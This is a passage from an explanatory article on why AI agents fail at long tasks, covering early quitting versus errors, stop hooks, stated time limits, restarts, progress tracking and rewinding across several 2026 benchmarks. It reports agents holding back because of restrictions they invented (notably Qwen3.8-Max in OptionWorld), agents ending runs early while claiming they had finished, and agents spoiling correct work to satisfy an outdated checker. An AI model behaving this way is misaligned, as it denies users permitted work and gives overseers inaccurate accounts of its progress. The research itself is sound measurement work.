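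One model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version of the task, but in only 573 of 800 at the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B, most of the drop in accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and asking for more steps made little difference on its own.

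The result comes from small models on an artificial task, but it weakens the idea that a long task is a series of short ones. The same early steps can be harder in a longer task, so success may decline with length even if agents never quit and their errors do not build up. The apparent rise in hazard from METR's repeated runs may therefore partly reflect long tasks being harder from the start.

### The competing-risks problem

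Even if we knew the true hazard within each task, we would not know what it consisted of. Suppose that every task is equally hard per minute, that an agent makes a fatal error at a constant rate a, and that it quits at a constant rate q. A run succeeds only if neither happens, so the success rate on a task of length t is

e^(−(a + q)t)

The curve depends only on the sum of the error rate, a, and the quit rate, q. A half-life of two hours implies a sum of about 0.35 per hour, whether the agent fails through errors, quits or a mix of both. Repeating the runs would not separate the two rates either, because the results would agree equally often whatever the mix.

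Suppose someone reads the transcripts and finds that 30% of the failures are quits. The two rates are then about 0.10 per hour for quitting and 0.24 per hour for errors. We still couldn't tell from these rates how much better the agent would do if it never quit, because that depends on what would have happened in the runs it abandoned.

| What would have happened to the runs the agent quit | Success on two-hour tasks without quitting | Length at which half the runs succeed |
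|---|---|---|
| All would have failed anyway | 50% | 2 hours |
| They would have failed through errors at the same rate as other runs | 62% | 2.86 hours |
| All would have succeeded | 65% | 3.6 hours |

An agent may quit only after a mistake has ruined the work, in which case the run would still fail if the agent were made to continue. In the failed research runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed, every run that stopped early contained an earlier mistake that contributed to the failure.

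In the second case, quitting is independent of errors. Removing quitting leaves only the error rate, which is 70% of the total, so the half-life becomes 2 ÷ 0.7 = 2.86 hours. That is an upper limit if the runs the agent would have quit do no better than the others when they continue. The third case would require an agent that stops mainly when its work is going well, perhaps because it submits a nearly complete program without a final check.

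Statisticians call this the competing-risks problem. In medicine, for example, a study may record how many patients died of cancer and how many of heart disease. Researchers cannot tell from those numbers how long patients would live if nobody died of cancer, because the people who died of cancer may have had unusually weak or unusually strong hearts. To find out, they need evidence about what happens when one of the causes is removed.

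A success curve therefore cannot separate quitting from errors, even with the recorded cause of each failure. Quitting may also affect the horizon too little to notice. In the second case, eliminating all quits lengthens the horizon by 43%. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow that much in less than two months, and the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was many times larger.

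Agents may not quit at a constant rate per minute of human time either. An agent might tend to submit after a certain number of steps, which would rarely matter on short tasks but would make it fail most long ones. Its quitting rate would then rise with task length. But Zhao's results imply that mixing tasks of different difficulty could hide even this pattern in the overall curve.

### How much of a score curve comes from runs ending

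Researchers can measure how much early endings affect the total score when a benchmark records scores throughout a run. Zheng and colleagues did this for AutoLab, the research-engineering benchmark on which most agents ended their own runs. The curve from such a benchmark shows the average score on a fixed set of tasks as the time budget elapses, whereas METR's compares success across tasks of different lengths. The average score rises quickly at first and then flattens, either because agents have stopped or because those still working are making less progress.

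Once a run has ended, its best score cannot change. The average rate of gain at any moment is therefore exactly

share of runs still working × average rate of gain among those runs

Zheng and colleagues compared an early part of the budget, from 10% to 35%, with a late part, from 60% to the end. Between the two, the share of runs still working fell from 81% to 44%, and the slope of the curve fell by a factor of almost nine, from 79.7 to 9.1 points per full budget. The decline in working runs accounts for a factor of about 1.8, and slower progress in the runs that continued accounts for about 4.8. These two factors multiply, so Zheng and colleagues compared their logarithms. On that scale, the decline in working runs explains 27.9% of the flattening (95% interval 21.7% to 35.0%), and slower progress explains the rest.

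The two parts are partly connected. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained fastest while they worked but also stopped earliest, so slower models made up more of the remaining runs. Some of the decline in progress may therefore be due to the faster models stopping. But those two models might also have slowed down if they had continued.

The same distinction explains why Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rank last by gain per unit of declared budget but first by gain per unit of working time. Zheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest gain per unit of declared budget, at 51.9 points, and GPT-5.5 the lowest, at 32.3. Dividing these figures by each model's gain per unit of working time implies that GPT-5.5 worked for just over a quarter of the available time and DeepSeek V4 Pro for about four fifths.

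Which of the two rankings is right depends on the purpose. A user who has set aside eight hours and wants the best result cares about the first, while one who pays for the time an agent works may care more about the second.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that stopped earliest, would have scored 13.4 and 7.3 points higher on AutoLab if the harness had used the leftover time to start a fresh run whenever the agent quit, and kept the best result. The average gain across all seven models would have been 4.4 points. The restarts would also have reversed the order of 4 of the 21 pairs of models, all of which included one of these two. Zheng and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the share of the budget each model used and its gain per unit of working time alongside its score, and state whether the harness lets agents stop.

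The 27.9% describes how one benchmark's average score flattened over time, with seven models and one harness, so it isn't the share of agents' failures that quitting causes. A different mix of models would change it. The figure also counts the runs that ended but doesn't show what they would have gained by continuing, so the competing-risks problem remains unsolved. AutoLab rewards every further improvement, but on METR's tasks a run usually either passes or fails, so an agent that stops early with a correct solution loses nothing.

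## What happens when agents are made or encouraged to continue

Records of finished runs cannot show what an agent would have achieved if it had kept working. To find out, researchers have removed the option to stop, asked the agent to carry on, or told it at the outset that it could work for longer. The model learns nothing new from these methods, so any gain ought to come from a greater willingness to continue, but most of the experiments also changed something else.

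### Removing the option to finish

The best-known early example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025), in which agents had to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, a job that takes a human expert at least several days. The agent reads the paper, writes all the code and runs the experiments, without looking at the original authors' code. A rubric hidden from the agent divides each paper into small requirements, 8,316 in total, and the agent's score is the weighted share it meets.

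In the first harness, the model could end the run at any time. Most models, though not Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended early, claiming either that they had finished or that they had hit a problem they could not solve. Agents also had to supply a script that would regenerate the paper's results. These scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, against a limit of 12 hours, which suggests that they contained little of the experimental work.

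Starace and colleagues then built a second harness that removed the option to finish early. The score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, and that of the smaller o3-mini rose from 2.6% to 8.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not been quitting early, scored lower, falling from 21.0% to 16.1%.

Those results fit the view that stopping was o1's main problem, but the second harness also had new prompts, which advised the model to work in small steps as well as telling it to continue. Claude's score fell by about five points under the new set-up, which shows that the set-up could affect results for reasons unrelated to early stopping. Starace and colleagues suspected that the prompts suited OpenAI's models better. It is therefore unclear how much of o1's 11-point gain came from each change. o1 also remained well behind doctoral researchers, who reached 41.4% on three of the papers after 48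 hours, taking the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for o1.

### Refusing every stop

Two 2026 benchmarks required all agents to keep working. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 25 tasks that involved speeding up the software that trains and runs AI systems. Each run lasted 12 or 24 hours, and a stop hook kept agents from finishing early. Agents could submit versions for scoring on private tests throughout the run, and the best valid one counted.

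Of the 150 runs, 135 improved their best score in the second half of the budget, mostly by small amounts. Among runs that already had a score at halfway, the median gain was about 3%, though 33 runs gained more than 10%. In 51 runs the agent set a new best after going at least a quarter of the budget without one, but the new score was more than 1% higher in only 29 of them. Some of the smallest gains may be luck, because a run counts as improving if it gets just one better result in 6 or 12 hours, and speed measurements vary a little from one test to the next. Other gains were clearly not luck, such as on a task about compressing the memory of a video generator, where Qwen 3.8 Flash's best score stayed at 6.05 for almost seven hours and then rose to 8.58.

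The hook applied to every run, so there is no comparison group of agents that were free to stop, and many of the 135 might have kept going without it. Hu and colleagues do describe three runs in which the agent declared that it had finished and the hook sent it back to work. GLM 5.3 Flash then raised its score by 24.8%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 14.0% and GPT-6 Astra by 7.3%. Each case compares the same agent's score before and after it continued from the same code, a comparison that recorded runs lack. But Hu and colleagues chose the three as illustrations, and they don't report how often an agent declared completion, went back to work and failed to improve its score.

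Requiring agents to keep working did not make them perform equally well. Claude Opus 5.5 won 17 of the 25 tasks, while GLM 5.3 Flash came last or nearly last on most of them. On one task, GLM took 1,715 actions and ended with a program that ran at 118 trillion operations per second, while Qwen reached 296 trillion in 884 actions. Some agents spent part of their time on uninformative tests, which a harness that counts hours or actions would still record as persistence. Qwen compared 20 versions of a program without noticing at first that every trial was running the same stored copy, and GLM edited one function while timing another with the same name.

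*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, is larger and covers science, software, mathematics, office work and games. It has 134 tasks, which take human experts 57 hours on average, and five models made three 12-hour attempts at each. According to Zheng and colleagues, its harness also refuses to let agents stop. Single runs are erratic, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs, but the average over all the tasks follows a smooth curve:

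S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average best score after t hours, S_max is the level at which the curve would eventually flatten, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway to S_max, and β measures how sharply scores rise around t_mid. The same formula still fitted when a smaller set of tasks ran for 28 hours and an even smaller set ran for 72 hours.

Zheng and colleagues calculated from the published curves that 31% to 43% of each model's gain between hours two and twelve came after hour six. If agents improved at a steady rate, the figure would be 60%, because six of those ten hours come after hour six. If they gained the same amount each time the elapsed time doubled, it would be about 39%, because going from six hours to twelve is one of the roughly 2.6 doublings between two and twelve. The measured range fits the second pattern far better. Scores on this benchmark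 therefore flatten even though agents cannot quit, and the elapsed time has to double for each further gain of the same size.

### Asking a finished agent to carry on

A milder intervention is to ask the agent to continue. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off. The agents did short office jobs, such as creating tickets, reassigning work or moving files, in web services like the project tracker Linear. The message was neutral: "Continue checking and completing the original user request. Preserve valid work already completed." An agent could receive it twice.

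Each of 44 runs was saved at two points, and the agent was restarted from both with a neutral message. The first point was early in the run, just after the agent first tried to change something. At that point 32 of the 44 jobs were incomplete, and the message led to a correct result in 30 of them. The second point was where the agent had ended the run itself. By then 42 of the 44 runs had succeeded. The agents made no further edits after the message, and the two failed runs still failed.

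In the second result, the experimenters had interrupted the agents and the message let them resume, so it isn't strong support for prompting agents to continue after they stop on their own. Only the first result concerns agents that believed they were done. With just two failures to repair, it shows little more than that both agents stood by their mistakes.

Ning and colleagues compared the neutral message with a verifier gate. In one version, a small program written earlier by a DeepSeek model checked the agent's result. If the program did not accept the result, the agent got the neutral message with an opening sentence saying so. Starting from the early save points, agents delivered correct work in 33 of 44 cases with this gate, compared with 42 with the neutral message and 41 with a gate that used a fresh judgment by a model each time.

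The programs caused the trouble because many of them remembered details that were no longer true. Across both sets of save points, they held back 17 results, of which 13 were correct. In three runs the agent spoiled a result that had been right. In one, it had assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the program still expected the old team. After the rejection, the agent moved two issues to the old team and the program approved them. A stop hook also implies that something is unfinished, and an agent that takes this at face value may go looking for a fault in sound work. (A completion gate that checks an exact count of items, as in PushBench, is less exposed to this problem.)

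### Starting again with the time left over

A harness can also let the agent stop and give the remaining time to a fresh run. Zheng and colleagues tested this rule by replaying recorded runs. When a run ended early, they drew another recorded run of the same model on the same task, let it use the remaining time and kept the better score. They repeated this until the time or the recorded runs ran out. Scores rose by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE.

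The restarts added working time that the agents would otherwise have left unused, equal to about a quarter of a task's time budget on AutoLab and a fifth on FrontierSWE. Models that had used less of their budget before the restarts tended to gain more from them, with a correlation between share used and gain of −0.71 on AutoLab and −0.93 on FrontierSWE.

Taking time away from a run that is still working lowers scores. When the replay stopped a run after 10% of its budget and gave an equal amount of time to a fresh one, it scored 5.8 points lower on AutoLab and 5.1 lower on FrontierSWE than when the first run continued. On AutoLab, continuing still scored 6.2 points higher when the run had gone 30% of the budget without improving. A run already under way has code, test results and notes that a new run must rebuild, so an hour is usually more useful to the old run than to a new one.

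The replay assumes that a fresh run with three hours left behaves like the first three hours of a run that had twelve. Zheng and colleagues justify this by pointing out that agents on AutoLab rarely check the time. Claude models behaved quite differently in a later experiment.

### Telling an agent that it has longer

Cole and colleagues ran six models on their engineering benchmark, OWE-Bench, at time limits starting from 1/128 of the normal limit. They changed only the limit and the sentence that stated it. The table shows average scores at the four longest limits. A score of 0 represents the starting solution, and 100 represents the estimated ceiling.

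| Model | One eighth | One quarter | One half | Full limit | Share of full limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 74% |

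The two GPT models worked almost up to every time limit, so a shorter limit gave them less working time. The two Claude models stopped by themselves after using a similar share of each limit, even though the limits varied 128-fold. Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of the time allowed, and Claude Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%. An agent that stopped when the job was done would use a smaller share of a longer limit, so these two models seem to adjust how much work they do to the time allowed. The deadline almost never cut Opus off, so for that model the experiment mostly varied the time limit stated in the instructions.

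Cole and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 on two tasks under different stated time limits, with 48 runs per task at each limit, except for 96 aircraft runs at the four-hour limit. In aircraft design, agents told they had eight hours scored 14.3 points higher than agents told they had four (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7). In forecasting storm surges, the same change added 7.1 points (3.6 to 10.5). No run reached its limit. Most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours (38 of 48 on the aircraft task and 40 of 48 on storm surges), so the agents told they had four hours could usually have done the same amount of work, but they stopped sooner. On the aircraft task, the four-hour agents typically stopped after 1.1 hours.

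This is better evidence about disposition than a stop hook provides, because a longer limit doesn't suggest to the agent that anything is wrong with its work. About a fifth of the eight-hour runs continued past the fourth hour, which the other group could not do, so a little of the gain may depend on having the extra time as well as expecting it.

Cole and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the time limit determined how quickly Opus used its twelve test flights on the aircraft task. It typically used the last one after 51 minutes with a four-hour limit and after 79 minutes with an eight-hour limit. When the instructions gave it sixteen hours, it spaced the flights about four times as far apart as with eight. It also usually kept working for another 2.6 hours after the last flight, whereas previously it had submitted within about 20 minutes. It scored a further 10.8 points (2.1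 to 19.3), though the comparison runs dated from three days earlier. Thinking more between scarce tests is a better way of working, but it required no new skill.

GLM-5.3 worked for 1.61 hours when told it had sixteen hours for the aircraft task, compared with 1.57 hours when told it had eight, and its score was the same. Stating a longer limit is therefore an easy way to make some models persist, but it doesn't work on others. Because GLM-5.3 worked for about the same time in both cases, the result can't show whether it would have improved if it had been kept working longer.

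The Claude results also weaken the evidence from the replay of restarts. Zheng and colleagues used recorded runs in which the agent could see the full time budget. If the harness instead tells a freshly started Claude agent that only three hours remain, the agent will probably plan for three hours and stop before they are up.

### An extra hour, or a second attempt

An agent that has already worked for hours has less to gain from continuing. When Cole and colleagues gave 192 finished pieces of work one more hour under the neutral instruction, scores rose by an average of half a point (95% interval −1.0 to 2.0). Both tasks, designing concrete frames and arranging program code in memory, have a four-hour limit, so the extra hour was a fifth hour of work. In full-length runs on these tasks, the score rose by about 9 points in the second hour and 2 in the fourth.

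The extra hour went to a new run of the same model, which received only the finished file from the earlier attempt. It had to work out what the file did and had no record of which ideas had already failed. An agent that continued its original run might have gained more.

Cole and colleagues also tested whether the time would be better spent on a second attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol worked on five tasks, either in one run with the full time limit or in two separate runs with half the limit each, submitting whichever of the two did better on the cases the agent could see. Across 1,440 runs, one long run scored 5.7 points higher (4.2 to 7.2) than the short run chosen this way. A single short run scored 9.7 points below a long one, so choosing between two closed only 4.0 points of the gap. Choosing by the hidden scores would still have left the short run 3.4 points below the long one.

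Halving the time limit lowered both models' scores, but for different reasons. Sol normally works up to the deadline, so the change halved its working time. Opus never ran out of time under either limit, so its whole loss came from stopping sooner because the stated limit was shorter. On the tasks' own scoring scales, Opus lost about 10 points and Sol lost about 8.

The advantage of one long run over two short ones varied with the task. It was about 13 points when the agent had to train a small language model to handle longer texts, and 7 to 8 points on buildings and aircraft. There was no difference on arranging program code or filling cloud gaps in satellite images. Hu and colleagues found something similar when they gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the same total hours as one, two or four runs. The best of four short runs reached 102.6% of the single long run's score on small self-contained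 pieces of code, but only 77.3% on complete training or serving systems. Those systems also took longest to improve, typically needing 41% of the budget to get within a tenth of their final score, so a quarter-length run would have ended before that point.

### Why the gains differ so much

Unused time explains much of the spread. In the OWE-Bench runs, the GPT models gained about 5 points with each doubling of the time limit. If an agent that improves at that rate stops after using a share f of the allowed time, it gives up log₂(1 ÷ f) doublings.

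| When the agent stops | Doublings left | Likely gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|
| At 21% of the budget | 2.25 | About 11 points |
| At 75% | 0.42 | About 2 points |
| At 95% | 0.07 | Less than half a point |
| At the end, with a quarter more time added | 0.32 | About 1.6 points |

The first row describes an agent that stops about as early as GPT-5.5 did on AutoLab, where restarts would have added 13.4 points. The last row corresponds to the extra hour, and 1.6 points is within the measured interval. This is only a rule of thumb, because the rate varies between models and tasks and the doublings compare separate runs. Still, it shows why telling an agent to keep working can seem very effective on one benchmark but a waste of money on another.

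Continuing also helps only if the work can still be improved and the model is able to improve it. Agents in the web-service experiment had nearly always finished correctly, so the message could add almost nothing. GLM-5.3 was 88 points below the ceiling on OWE-Bench, but a limit 128 times as long raised its score by only 11 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash left 44% of its full limit unused, but using all of it would probably have added only two or three points to its score of 12.4, because the last doubling of the limit had added so little.

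By the same arithmetic, stopping early might account for only about 4 of the 58 points between Claude Opus 5.5, a strong model, and the ceiling. It used 75% of the full time limit and gained 10 points from the last doubling. A longer limit would recover more points, as it did for the aircraft designs, but that would mean the agent needed more time, not that it stopped too soon. Even the sixteen-hour aircraft designs closed only a little over half of the distance from the starting design to the ceiling.

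### How more work can make the result worse

On Infrathon, EdgeBench, AutoLab and FrontierSWE, continuing can't lower an agent's score, because these benchmarks score its best version. OWE-Bench grades the last submission, as most users would. On its aircraft task, some agents kept working past their best design and handed in a worse one. On average, the final design scored 4.7 points below the best one submitted in the same run, on the task's own scale. The loss was smaller on most other tasks, and on some of them it was mainly grading noise.

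Under the neutral instruction, 54% of the extra-hour runs improved the finished work and 25% made it worse. When Claude Opus 5.5 went back to its arrangements of program code, their score fell by 5.1 points on average, although their score on the cases it could see did not change.

Whether persistence helps can depend on how the harness treats earlier versions. The restarts that Zheng and colleagues replayed raised scores only because the harness kept the best result. When it returned the last attempt's result instead, the same restarts scored 7.7 points below a single ordinary run on AutoLab and 8.6 below on FrontierSWE. The last attempt starts from scratch with less time and may be unfinished at the deadline.

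A benchmark that grades every submission can easily keep the best version, but elsewhere someone has to work out which version is best. Cole and colleagues tested choosing the saved version that did best on the cases the agent could see. Across 576 runs of the two four-hour tasks, this changed the hidden score by less than a tenth of a point on average. Choosing the version that was actually best would have added 2.8 points, though part of that gain came from grading noise. Restoring a saved version also can't undo some changes, such as reassigning a ticket in a live service. If the invoice agent breaks its handling of typed invoices in its sixth hour, the company can go back to a better version from the second hour only if the harness saved it and someone can tell that it was better.

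## What happens when agents get help with the work itself

Besides keeping an agent from stopping, a harness can list what the agent has finished, supply a fact it missed, or restore its files to their state before a mistake. If agents failed mainly because they quit, this help would add little once the harness prevented quitting. In most experiments so far, it added a great deal, although in some the harness did part of the agent's job.

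### Keeping count

PushBench offers the clearest comparison because each item is easy and only the number of items makes a task long. In the repository-scanning tasks, an agent searches the files of three well-known Python projects for items that fit a description and must submit 10, 25, 50 or 100 of them. In the work-unit tasks, it gets a backlog of small jobs, such as checking a column in a data file, and must complete 3, 5, 10 or 20. A program checks each item during the run.

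Cai and colleagues ran both kinds of task under their three controllers: the standard controller, the completion-gated controller, which stops the agent from finishing early, and the tracking controller, which also keeps a record of the work. On work units, the tracking controller lists the open jobs, sends the agent back to the first one, and has it run the check after an edit. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by three models, each in two simple harnesses, Native and LangGraph.

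| Model and harness | Scanning, standard | Scanning, gated | Scanning, tracking | Work units, standard | Work units, gated | Work units, tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, Native | 2.8 | 8.3 | 72.2 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, LangGraph | 8.3 | 2.8 | 72.2 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1, Native | 30.6 | 33.3 | 72.2 | 0 | 0 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4.1, LangGraph | 30.6 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 0 | 0 | 29.2 |
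| GPT-5.4, Native | 30.6 | 47.2 | 69.4 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4, LangGraph | 16.7 | 22.2 | 77.8 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |

Across the six scanning rows, agents completed 43 of 216 tasks under the standard controller, 55 under the gate and 157 with tracking. On work units, they completed none of 144 backlogs under either of the first two controllers and 50 with tracking. Preventing agents from stopping was therefore not enough, and they often used the rest of their budget repeating themselves. When GPT-5.4 ran in LangGraph under the gate, 74% of its submissions on scanning tasks were duplicates.

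The gate raised the number of scanning tasks GPT-5.4 completed in the Native harness from 11 to 17 out of 36. It also raised the number of jobs GPT-4.1 finished per backlog from about one to about two and a half, a gain that a pass-or-fail score doesn't show. But there were only 36 scanning tasks and 24 backlogs, and each model attempted each one once per condition, so small differences between rows mean little.

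GPT-5.4's results on work units are suspicious because it did not finish a single job under the standard controller or the gate, although the jobs were easy and the older GPT-4.1 finished some. The harness is probably the cause, since agents in it tended to inspect the same material repeatedly without submitting anything. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in a set of 24 small coding repairs, where two harnesses completed none of the tasks without tracking, but 9 and 10 with it. Aider, an established coding agent, completed 22 of the 24 with or without tracking, so a tracking controller may add little to a good harness.

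The tracking controller also did some of the agent's work. Cai and colleagues tested its components using GPT-4.1 in LangGraph. Filtering out duplicates did no better than the gate alone, while remembering which pages the agent had searched brought success to 44%. Combining the two brought no further gain. Success rose to 72% only with a buffer for submitting items that had already turned up in the agent's searches, so the controller accounts for part of that score.

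### Help for agents that may still stop

Two other harnesses gave agents a general-purpose memory and let them decide when to finish. With either one, GPT-5.4 completed 72% of the scanning tasks, about as many as with the tracking controller. On work units, it completed 46% and 42% of the backlogs, more than with tracking. GPT-4.1 mini gained almost nothing from memory on scanning tasks, completing 0% and 6%. A model apparently has to be fairly strong to make use of it.

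GPT-5.4 with memory stopped before reaching the target in every scanning task it failed. The same was true of the backlogs it failed with one of the two memory systems. Early stopping had seemed a minor problem when agents were losing track of their work, but it accounted for nearly all the remaining failures once they could keep track. Nobody has added the gate to these memory systems, which is the obvious next test.

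Asking an agent to keep its own records helps much less than keeping them for it. Cai and colleagues gave the larger scanning tasks to two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each completed seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 items but only three of nine with a target of 100. Prompting them to track accepted items, searched pages and the number remaining did not change those totals.

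Tracking progress also seems to help on other tasks, though these studies isolate its effect less well. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), a team at Huawei built a harness for operating desktop software. It shows the model how many actions remain and which windows hold unsaved work, and it blocks a command that keeps failing in the same way. The agent can still stop at any time. With this harness, the agent completed 93.5% of the tasks in a standard test, 10.1 percentage points more than Anthropic's own agent with the same model. Some of that lead comes from other features, such as inspecting the machine before acting. Removing the features that manage state and context lowered the score by five to six points on tasks that span several applications. *EdgeBench* includes a comparison closer to PushBench's, in which GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 worked for 12 hours. Adding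 support for tracking progress often produced better results than a stop hook alone.

A stricter check on final answers does not by itself get much more work done either. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested a gate that accepts a final answer only if the agent cites records supporting every part of it and a program can recompute the result. On small synthetic data tasks, agents that started from an unfinished state ended with an unsupported answer in 40 of 66 runs under an ordinary controller and in none under the gate. But across runs from both finished and unfinished states, supported completions rose only from 92 to 97 out of 132. The agents had only four decisions and three extra tool calls per task, so a larger budget might have turned more refusals into finished work.

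### Going back to before the mistake

Tracking prevents an agent from losing its place, but it doesn't undo damage. To address this, Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind, which saves the agent's conversation and files at every decision. When the agent judges it is stuck, it picks an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and conversation to that point and adds the note.

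They compared this with two alternatives on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. One alternative is to continue from the current state, and the other is to start again with clean files plus notes on the earlier failures. After every submission, the agent learns only the first requirement it has failed. A run ends when the agent meets all the requirements or when five submissions in a row fail at the same one, so an agent cannot simply quit. Zhuang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

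| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2 | 33.7 | 78.7 |
| Restart with notes | 78.0 | 43.1 | 70.8 |
| Rewind with notes | 87.8 | 51.2 | 83.1 |

GPT-5.4 gained 26 points from rewinding on MettleBench. The harness already kept every agent working, so the gain cannot come from a greater willingness to continue. The smaller model's lead over restarting could be chance. Working longer did not guarantee success. Kimi K2.5 averaged 312 recorded steps when it continued and completed 28% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 50 steps.

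In one task, persistence could not undo a mistake. GPT-5.4 mini had to fix a library that reads astronomical images, then produce a catalogue that covered six deliberately broken test files, without changing those files. The continuing agent fixed the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. It later made new broken files, but they did not match the originals, and it finished with nine of ten requirements met. The restarting agent got the originals back on each of 26 attempts but lost its finished repairs every time, and it ended with eight requirements met. The rewinding agent also used the wrong setting, but it went back to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs and met all ten requirements.

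Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs in which a continuing agent had got stuck, and resumed each from the same state with two agents, one that could only continue and one that could also rewind. Both were told about the repeated failure and asked to try something different. The agent that could only continue completed 4 of the 50 tasks, while the one that could rewind completed 15. The continue-only condition comes close to applying a stop hook to a stuck agent. Rewinding still left 35 tasks unsolved, so stuck agents need more than a way to undo damage.

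Rewinding helps only if the files, the conversation and the notes are consistent with each other. GPT-5.4's success on MettleBench fell from 88% to 44% when the system restored the conversation but not the files, and to 51% when it discarded the notes, both worse than never rewinding. Success was 66% when it restored the files but kept the old conversation, which fits the earlier finding that a history full of mistakes makes a model more likely to err. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), returning to an earlier state while keeping the lessons learned also improved average results on three other benchmarks.

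Rewinding also helped more on longer runs. When Zhuang and colleagues divided the tasks into thirds by how many steps the continuing agent took, rewinding had a modest advantage over the best alternative in the shortest third and a much larger one in the other two. Poor recovery from errors would produce this pattern. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and rewinding raises the share of errors it repairs from 50% to 75%, its success rate rises from 90% to 95% on a 20-step task, but from 37% to 61% on a 200-step task.

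Another, less interesting explanation is that a continuing agent takes many steps partly because it is stuck, so the longer groups contain more of the tasks it was already struggling with. Grouping tasks by the length of a reference solution would avoid this. The benchmark also suits rewinding because it includes many operations that ordinary tools cannot reverse, such as deleting a column of data, though every task can be solved without going back. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it cannot recall a message or cancel a payment.

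Preventing mistakes was harder than reversing them. When a small model checked every proposed action and blocked those it classified as unsafe, GPT-5.4 completed only 34% of the MettleBench tasks.

### Missing facts, reminders and imagined rules

PushBench and MettleBench give the agent a defined job, but a personal assistant often has to notice that something needs doing. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put six AI systems in charge of eight simulated lives for 60 days each, with 24 problems hidden in each life. For example, an insurer might list a premium as unpaid although the bank has a receipt. The agent has to compare the records, contact the right people, get any approval it needs and act before a deadline.

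The table shows how far the systems got, as a percentage of all problems over three runs.

| System | Understood the problem in time | Took a suitable action | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.8 | 68.6 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 57.1 | 48.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.9 | 40.6 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 54.3 | 40.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 37.5 | 30.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.2 | 28.0 | 23.6 |

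GPT-6 Astra ran in a different harness from the others, which may explain some of its lead. All six systems did worse at acting on a problem than at understanding it, and the gap was largest for Grok 4.6. In almost half of the 2,096 failures, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the main cause of each failure, excluding 160 caused by ordinary limits such as quotas. In 30% of cases, agents lacked information or had not put it together. In 21%, they failed to take an available action or to change an approach that wasn't working. In 19%, they held back because of a restriction they had invented. Less common errors made up 8%, and the researchers could not determine the cause of the rest from the records.

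These invented restrictions are the best evidence so far of something like timidity. They accounted for 30% of Qwen3.8-Max's failures and 23% of Claude Fable 5.1's, but only 2% of GPT-6 Astra's. In one run, Qwen's request for a rent review was rejected on the grounds that its evidence did not match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing, though nothing in the rejection called for one, and saved a note to retry when that record arrived. Five days later it reported that it had not retried because the record had not come.

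Qwen's mistake over the rent was a false belief, which then stayed in its memory. It was not generally reluctant to try again. In the same run, it correctly waited for a daily limit to reset on another matter and retried the next day. Across all its runs, it made 12,553 tool calls, compared with 8,049 for Claude Fable 5.1, and succeeded 206 times, compared with Fable's 208. About 44% of the extra calls only reported risks or set up conditions to watch for.

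Three small experiments tried to rescue stalled work. In the first, Zhang and colleagues restarted Gemini 3.1 Pro from three saved points in failed runs. The agent lacked facts it could have found by comparing two records. In one case, a college had credited a worker with 400 training hours, while the certification rules recognised 720 with a supervisor's proof. The researchers ran three attempts from each point without the missing facts and three with them. At two of the points, supplying the facts raised success from none of the three attempts to all three. At the third, one attempt with the facts failed, and the graders could not decide whether the other two had succeeded.

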